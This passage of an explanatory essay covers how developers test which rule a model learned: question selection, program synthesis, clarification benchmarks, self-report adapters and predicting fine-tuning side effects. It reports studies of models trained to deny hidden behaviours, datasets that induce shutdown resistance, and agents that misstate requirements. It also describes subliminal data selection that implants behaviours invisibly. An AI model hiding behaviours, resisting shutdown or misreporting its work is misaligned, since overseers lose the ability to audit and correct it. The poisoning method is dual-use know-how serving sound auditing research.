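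The shortcut fails when a rule doesn't determine the answer. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. The answer is hard to predict, so its entropy is high, but it would be just as hard to predict if the person's taste in films were known. The full formula subtracts this leftover uncertainty:

expected information = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer under each rule

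The same correction applies to users who make mistakes. If a user gets 10% of yes/no answers wrong, an even split yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so identifying a rule takes roughly twice as many questions.

Language models can do worse when their questions split the candidates unevenly. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a model has to identify one of *N* documents with exactly log₂ *N* yes/no questions, so it can be certain of the answer only if every question halves the remaining candidates. How evenly a model's questions divided the answers between yes and no was the strongest single predictor of its rank. GLM-5.3 got a "yes" 44% of the time, which gives 0.99 bits per question, and won 66% of its games. A model whose questions each picked out a fifth of the remaining documents would get 0.72 bits per question and, starting from 1,024 documents, would still have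 about seven candidates after ten questions.

Models seem to choose better questions when they first write down the possible solutions. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, had models list possible solutions and pick the question expected to give the most information about those solutions. This resolved ambiguity more effectively than having the models reason only about which question to ask.

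### How program synthesisers narrow the choice

In the simplest form of programming by example, the user has to find an example that distinguishes the intended program from others that fit the examples so far. Peleg and colleagues show that this can take a lot of work. To rule out the program that chose a letter pair by alphabetical order, the user had to read the code, notice the problem and invent a string whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet.

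The user can instead comment on the program itself. The synthesiser shows the intermediate result of each step, and the user can ban a step, such as "take the last two characters", or keep one, such as "split the string into pairs". In a study with 32 developers, participants strongly preferred this to giving examples and completed each round faster. But those who could use only this kind of feedback sometimes needed more rounds and were more likely to accept a wrong program. The two kinds of feedback work best together, because examples can't separate two programs that give the same output on every input, even if one is much easier to read, and a user who looks only at the code may miss an input on which it fails.

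A synthesiser can also run its candidate programs on a collection of inputs, pick an input on which they disagree, and ask the user for the correct output. The tool SampleSy compares inputs by the share of candidates that the least helpful answer would eliminate, and picks the input with the largest share.

*FlashProfile* (Padhi, Jain and colleagues, 2018) chooses questions without comparing programs. It groups a column of text by format and asks the user to complete the entry that is most unlike those already completed. In 86% of 163 tasks for which Excel's FlashFill needs more than one example, this method led to the right program with the fewest possible examples. It would probably have helped the user who wanted everything after the underscore, because B_DS2345 has a different format from the three examples that ended in digits. But the most unusual entry won't always narrow down the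 candidate programs, because they may all give the same output for it and different outputs for an entry that looks ordinary.

### Multiple-choice questions about behaviour

Giving the correct output for a table or a crowded photograph is tedious and easy to get wrong. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that describes a situation in words and offers a few possible behaviours to choose from.

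In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She supplies one edited photo, but four programs would have produced it. They leave unblurred, respectively, Alice, anyone smiling, anyone blonde, or whoever is furthest left. Socrates asks her to imagine a photo of three people:

- Alice, who is blonde and smiling but not furthest left
- Person X, who is smiling and furthest left but not blonde
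- Person Y, who is blonde but neither smiling nor furthest left

It then asks who should remain unblurred. "Only Alice" fits the intended program, "Alice and X" fits the smile rule, "Alice and Y" fits the blonde rule, and "none of the above" fits the position rule, which would leave only X unblurred. This question separates all four programs, which no single yes/no question could do.

To construct a question, Socrates first works out conditions under which pairs of programs must give different results. It picks a condition that separates many pairs and is still simple to describe. Then it groups the programs by what they would do in that situation and merges the groups into at most four answers of similar size. A language model puts the result into plain English. The measure of a question's power is:

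power = 1 − (programs that fit the most popular answer / all remaining programs)

This is the minimum share of programs that the user's answer will eliminate. For Alice's photo it is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Socrates subtracts a penalty for complexity, so it may choose a slightly weaker question that is easier to understand.

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly, and it found the intended program every time. Two earlier methods that ask for outputs solved 77.5% and 76.2% of the tasks with tables and nested data files, and a third solved 85.5% of the image tasks. Most of their failures occurred because these methods choose questions from a fixed set of inputs, stop when the remaining programs agree on that set, and return one of those programs at random. For instance, if Alice were the only blonde person in the set of photos, no photo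 in it could distinguish "Alice" from "anyone blonde", but a description of an imaginary photo could.

The researchers also had 18 computer science students answer both kinds of question. The table shows how often they answered correctly.

| Type of task | Multiple choice | Giving the output |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| Nested data files | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
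| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| All | 88.5% | 64.1% |

Answering took about as long either way, except with tables, where multiple choice was 38 seconds faster.

These results make the perfect score on the 157 tasks less impressive. A wrong answer eliminates the intended program, and real users answered more than a tenth of the multiple-choice questions wrongly. If a task takes five questions and the errors are independent, a user with 88.5% accuracy gets all five right only 54% of the time. A user with 64.1% accuracy does so 11% of the time, so multiple choice is still a large improvement. In the benchmark, the intended program was also always among the candidates from the start, which no real synthesiser can guarantee.

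### Language models that ask before they act

A language model can ask about a task without a formal list of programs. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who enjoys articles about tennis. The user could mean coverage of professional matches or advice on serving, and a few sample articles might not show whether they also enjoy tennis-themed satire.

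In a study with 388 participants, GPT-4 questioned some of them for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. The questions covered which articles a person would read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked about borderline cases it had invented, yes/no questions, or open-ended questions. For comparison, other participants wrote a description of their preferences, and some labelled existing articles.

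Questioning led to better final predictions than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons. Yes/no questions did better in all three subjects, though the study was too small to confirm this for the stolen bread subject. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. Descriptions fall short partly because people don't foresee their own exceptions. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

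The researchers in that study told the model to ask questions, but models often don't ask without such an instruction. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. When simply asked to answer, even the models that requested clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made them ask even less. The models were old by late 2026, with GPT-4.1 among the newest.

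More recent agents still rarely ask for clarification unless told to. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made parts of the instructions vague or removed them. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). In three of the harnesses, the agents asked in only 9% to 11% of the underspecified runs, and in the fourth, 27%.

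Nobody answered these requests. When an agent made one during a run, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions, to estimate how it would have done with an answer. A run was successful if the agent finished the task and obeyed all its constraints.

| Instructions | Successful runs | Estimate if the agents' requests had been answered |
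|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints vague | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Unclear constraints are the most worrying case because an agent can break them and still appear to succeed. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke a constraint every time they finished a task. That test is harsh, since an agent may have no reason to suspect an unstated prohibition. But even when the instructions mentioned the constraints without making their scope clear, agents obeyed them in fewer than half of the runs.

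Agents do much better when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 programming tasks on real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agents received an incomplete request and an instruction to clarify the important details with a simulated client before writing any code. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every test.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
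|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap in performance between incomplete and complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% of the tasks after asking questions. Depending on the model, agents later gave a wrong account of 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. The client answered patiently from a complete list of requirements, which real clients seldom have.

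Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in deciding to ask, and training can improve that. The model in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set. A model could score 100% by always asking, so the researchers also tested whether their model recognised instructions that were already clear. Across vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

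### When nobody has a list of rivals

Photographs have so many properties that a developer may not know which rivals to list. One solution is to have training produce them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models on the same data and penalise them for relying on the same features. The penalty uses each model's input gradient, a list of how much the output changes when each input number changes slightly. For two models with gradients *g₁* and *g₂*, it is:

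penalty = cos²(*g₁*, *g₂*) = (*g₁* · *g₂*)² / (|*g₁*|² × |*g₂*|²)

In the example of red circles and blue squares, suppose that one input number represents colour and another represents shape. A model that uses only colour has the gradient (1, 0). If a second model also uses only colour, the penalty is 1. If it uses only shape, its gradient is (0, 1) and the penalty is 0. The second model can therefore lower its loss by switching to shape, and both models still classify every training image correctly. They classify a blue circle differently, so the developer learns that the training data fit both rules and has a new case to label.

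In real images, models could avoid the penalty by responding to different patterns of meaningless pixels. So Teney and colleagues use unlabelled images to estimate how natural images vary, and add another penalty that keeps the models sensitive to that variation. In one test, three models answered questions about pictures, such as whether the man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses. They gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the pictures.

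Training ordinary copies with different random seeds is easier but less dependable, since all the copies may learn the same shortcut. Other researchers have trained pairs of models to disagree as much as possible on new inputs. A pair can reveal only two options, but one test set Teney and colleagues used has four features that each predict the label. The features these methods find may also make no sense to people. If training fails to produce a second model that fits the data, one may still exist.

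A test can rule out only rival rules that are already on a list of candidates. That list may come from a user, a synthesiser's programming language, a language model or a set of diverse models, and the choice of questions depends on it. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) scores test cases by expected information, but it considers only the 20 most probable programs that fit the examples. A case on which those 20 agree scores zero, even if the twenty-first program would give a different answer.

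Suppose the office has tested all eight combinations of invoice, outside sender and urgent flag, and the system's answers match "invoice" every time. The system may instead be forwarding any message that contains a sum of money. If every invoice in the test included an amount and no other message did, both rules would give the same eight answers. The error would appear only when someone wrote about a salary, or sent an invoice as an attachment without mentioning the amount.

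Random tests offer some protection against rival rules that aren't on the list. An answer that contradicts every listed rule shows that the list is incomplete, even if the case looked uninformative beforehand. If the office checks 300 randomly chosen messages and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the system gets fewer than about 1% of such messages wrong, but this estimate doesn't apply to new kinds of message.

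## Asking the system for its rule and predicting it from the data

Like testing, the system's own description of its rule and the examples it learned from can suggest rival rules that nobody has listed. A developer can ask for a description whenever the system runs, and can study the examples before training starts. Neither source is reliable enough to replace testing.

### Answers that come with a rule

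*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* required models to give a rule in words as well as an answer for each grid puzzle. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to change a new grid in the same way. The 480 puzzles cover 16 simple ideas, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside".

The researchers gave the puzzles to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as images or as text with a number for each colour. They judged by hand whether each rule the models gave captured the intended idea, fit the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit them at all. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two, even though the colour numbers were an arbitrary code.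 This rule fit all the examples but gave a wrong answer on the new grid.

The table shows the results when the models could also use Python.

| Model | Correct grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

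People, who saw images, got 73% of the grids right, and only about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. With text, o3 was therefore slightly more accurate than people but relied on the intended idea less often. The comparison is uncertain because the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, so the share with an unintended or wrong rule could in theory be as high as 26%. It is also uneven because people never saw the colour numbers, which gave the models extra patterns to find.

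With images, the models gave the intended rule more often than the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or the exact position of an object. Accuracy alone therefore overstated how often they had found the intended idea in text, and understated it in images.

A stated rule is faithful if the model used it. The researchers couldn't observe this directly, so they checked whether each rule described the grid the model produced, whether or not the grid was correct. Excluding unclear rules and badly formatted grids, the rule did so in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of input.

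This check is most informative when rival rules produce different grids. If a model produces a wrong grid that only its odd rule would give, it probably used that rule. If two rules give the same correct grid, a rule that the model made up afterwards would match just as well. The totals combine both kinds of case. When the researchers ran 48 of the test cases three times, a model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so a stated rule may describe one run rather than the model's usual behaviour.

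### Describing a word learned from examples

A model that solves a grid puzzle has the examples in its prompt. After fine-tuning, the examples are gone, but a model can sometimes still describe its behaviour from what training changed in it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 to behave in certain ways, such as making risky decisions, and that the models could later describe these tendencies although no training example described them. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a very small change to a model is enough to produce this ability, but that it is specific to particular domains.

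Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, studied it in a simpler setting. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word. In one case, the prompts asked for the kind of answer the new word named, and the training answers were usually a single sentence. Other words stood for things such as flattery, refusals and wrong answers. No example explained what a word meant.

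The researchers then asked the model to describe each word, and a stronger model condensed its replies to twelve questions into one instruction. To test the instruction, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the intended effect it produced:

gap closed = (score with the description − ordinary score) / (score of the training answers − ordinary score)

The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average across seven words, compared with 92% for the words themselves. The best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

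Some accurate descriptions would mislead a human reader. The model gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap between the original length and the training answers' average of 1.2 sentences. The same request shortened answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

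A description can also pass the test and still state a different rule. For the word that meant wrong answers, the instruction asked for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, among other things. It closed 127% of the gap because the score measured how wrong the answers were, and gibberish is even more reliably wrong than the training answers.

### Training a model to report what it learned

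Fine-tuned models often describe their own behaviour poorly when simply asked. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models of three sizes described behaviours from their fine-tuning less than 10% of the time. The researchers then made hundreds of fine-tuned models with known behaviours and used them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model state its behaviour. For the largest Qwen3 model tested, with 14 billion parameters, the adapter raised the rate to 77.3% for new behaviours of similar kinds.

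They also tried an adapter on 56 larger models that had learned a worrying behaviour and had learned to deny it. With ten guesses per model, an AI agent that could use the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of its investigations, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Shenoy and colleagues name false reports as a major limitation, because on an unfamiliar model the adapter tends to describe behaviours from its own training set.

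In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a separate adapter for each model they audit. They measure how the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning prompts differs from its activity on ordinary prompts. Then they train the adapter to keep this difference present while the model answers general questions about itself. Another loss term keeps the model describing the behaviour in English instead of acting it out, for instance by replying in French.

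| Average over eight fine-tuned models | Shared adapter | Adapter for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct report in five tries | 39% | 66% |
| Responses that describe an invented behaviour | 59% | 29% |

Counting a question as a success if any of five responses is correct is generous. If each response had an independent 20% chance of being correct, about 67% of questions would count as successes. An auditor who read all five responses would still have to work out which one to believe.

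Because the second kind of adapter uses the fine-tuning data, its reports might only summarise the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this with a model learning to switch to French when a prompt contained a certain tag. They trained an adapter for each of five stages of the fine-tuning. The reports were correct for at most 8% of questions when the model had barely learned the switch, and for more than half once it had mostly learned it. The data were the same at every stage, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

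The reports sometimes described more than the examples showed. One model was fine-tuned only on false answers to trivia questions, but its reports described a tendency to say untrue things in general. An automated judge classed 420 of 500 reports from this model as broad in this way. But human and other independent raters checked a sample of reports from several models and agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels.

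Researchers had deliberately given nearly all of these models a particular behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead took 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured whether each had become safer or riskier than its original in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Asked whether they had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same, the models answered correctly 13% to 32% of the time, depending on the model family and the test, compared with 33% for random guessing.

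Adapters helped, but not by much in the hardest test, which used new models and new categories. The best adapter was right 56% of the time for Qwen models and 52% for Gemma models, while always giving the most common answer from the training set would have scored 48% and 51%. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity can't explain its answer in words. It did worse than the adapter in this test, but better when only the categories were new.

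### Why a convincing account may not match the behaviour

A model may describe itself as a typical assistant would. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, models tend to answer general questions about themselves with stock claims learned in earlier training, such as being helpful and harmless. Similarly, the shipping model trained by Baines and colleagues kept endorsing its charter after it had largely stopped following it.

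An account can also be true but leave out the part that matters. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on models that complied with harmful requests when the requests were in code. For seven of the nine models, the adapter identified the harmful compliance at least once, but no report mentioned the code. Another model had learned dozens of habits that a flawed scoring model rewards. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported the goal that connected them, which was to get high scores. A list of habits doesn't show what the model will do in a situation that none of them covers.

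How well a model's account of its behaviour matches what it does can depend on the subject of its fine-tuning data. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that, for some subjects, the self-reports of broadly misaligned models did not match their behaviour, and it warns against relying on self-reports alone to monitor misalignment.

### Guessing side effects by reading the data

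A developer who can predict what a model will learn from a dataset doesn't need to train the model to find out. Ye and colleagues tested such predictions on 64 of their datasets, each designed to cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One dataset consisted of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

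The analysis covers 21 machine-learning researchers, who each read eight of these datasets and chose from the list of eight behaviours. For each dataset, they initially saw ten examples, could open all 150 or so, and typically spent 2.6 minutes. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so Ye and colleagues scored the guesses in two ways.

| What counts as correct | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
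|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed behaviour that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour it was designed to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the researchers, but the 86% overstates its ability. When it missed the designed behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who always gave that answer, without reading the data, would have scored about as well as the researchers. The 57% is better evidence that the model could connect the data to a particular effect. Larger models weren't always better at this task.

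A real auditor has no list of eight behaviours to choose from. In an open-ended version, another model named four possible side effects for each dataset in the full collection, and for 19% of the datasets none of the four matched the designed effect at all.

Many of the effects depend more on the data than on the particular model. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a small Qwen model, but 72% of them also caused the designed behaviour in all five other models tested. The figure was 53% for datasets whose effect none of three AI auditors could identify. Even a perfect reader of the data would sometimes predict the wrong behaviour, because some effects failed to appear when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning.

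### What single examples don't show

Some datasets have an effect that no single example reveals. In a 2025 experiment on what its authors called subliminal learning, researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain such results by adding up many weak correlations. For a prompt *p*, a response *r* and an instruction *s*, such as "you really love owls", they define a score:

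score = log *P*(*r* | *p*, *s*) − log *P*(*r* | *p*)

The score is positive if the instruction would make the response more likely. A sequence of numbers might score 0.02, meaning the instruction to love owls makes it about 2% more likely. Nobody could notice that by reading the numbers. If 1,000 examples score 0.02 or −0.02 at random, their total is typically about 0.02 × √1,000, or 0.6. If all of them score 0.02, the total is 20, and training pushes the model in the direction of the instruction.

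Aden-Ali and colleagues used this to choose examples from an ordinary dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They kept the pairs for which a hidden instruction most strengthened the preference for the better answer. When the instruction was to answer in Spanish, a model trained on the selected pairs began to answer in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The effects also appeared in other families of models.

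The explanation relies on two assumptions that Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) set out in lecture notes with the same title. The first, for which there is evidence, is that log-probabilities are approximately linear in some shared set of about 10,000 dimensions. The second, a working hypothesis, is that fine-tuning mostly moves the model within that space without changing how the space represents each example. The selection method also seems to work less well on ordinary fine-tuning data. Ye and colleagues used it to make one dataset for each of their eight behaviours, and only four of the datasets passed their test for producing the behaviour.

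An auditor with access to a model's probabilities could use the same score to check a whole dataset for a suspected behaviour. But the auditor would have to supply an instruction to test, and so would first have to suspect that the behaviour involves owls.

### Predicting effects from the model's internal activity

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, ask what else changes when a developer trains a model on one value, such as honesty. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four base models on 49 of them, one at a time, using two training methods. Then they measured how often each model acted on each of the 66 values in situations where two values conflict. If the rate for a value was *a* before training and *a*′ afterwards, the effect is:

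effect = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the rate rose, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it fell

A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap. A fall from 60% to 30% counts as −0.5.

To predict these effects, Liu and colleagues had each base model write responses that support a value and responses that oppose it. They represented the value as the difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets of responses, and also tried related methods. They predicted that training on one value would strengthen another if the two had similar representations.

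The best of these methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. How alike two values sound may therefore be a poor guide to how much training on one affects the other. Such a method could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single similarity score, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

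A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so the method is more useful for deciding which side effects to test first than for ruling any out. It also starts from a value the developer has named. If the examples fit two values, the method can predict the side effects of each, but not which value the model will learn.

### From one field to another

After training, a rate measured in one field can help predict the rate in another. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* does this with the regular line that relates a persona's rate inside the field of training to its rate outside:

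Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8 for medical and cookery questions. If a model gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, its predicted rate of unsafe cookery advice is about 31%. If the medical rate is 84%, the predicted cookery rate is 62%.

The researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. Typically, the predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in flattery but only 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. One model was a clear exception for some pairs of fields. When the training data was about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others.

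Training only later layers also changed the line for unsafe advice. The slope from medical questions to home-repair questions was 0.37 when the researchers trained only the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Models that had learned the unsafe medical advice well therefore gave less unsafe advice elsewhere when the researchers had trained only the last layers. Flattery spread about equally in both cases, so a developer can't assume that training only the last layers will contain every kind of behaviour.

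### Cost, access and remaining errors

The methods differ in what they require and in the mistakes they are likely to leave.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Main remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a rule with each answer | Ordinary use of the model | Judging the rules | The model may not have used the stated rule |
| Adapter shared by many models | The model's weights | Hundreds of models with known behaviours, after which each use is cheap | Invented behaviours |
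| Adapter for one model | Weights and fine-tuning data | A short training run for each model | Fewer invented behaviours, but still many |
| Read the data | Fine-tuning data | Minutes per dataset | Effects spread thinly over many examples |
| Compare representations of values | The base model's weights | Writing example responses and running the model on them | Most of the variation, and which value the model will learn |
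| Use the line between two fields | A measured rate in one field | Several fine-tuned models to fit the line | Other behaviours, other fields and unusual models |

The office that forwards messages to accounts probably uses a model over the internet and has no access to its weights, but it can still read its own examples and ask the model for a rule. If the model's stated rule is "forward messages that mention a sum of money", the office has a rule that its eight test messages couldn't distinguish from "forward invoices", and it can test which one the model follows with a message about a salary. If the stated rule is "forward invoices", the office should still run that test, because a model that responds to sums of money could state the same rule.
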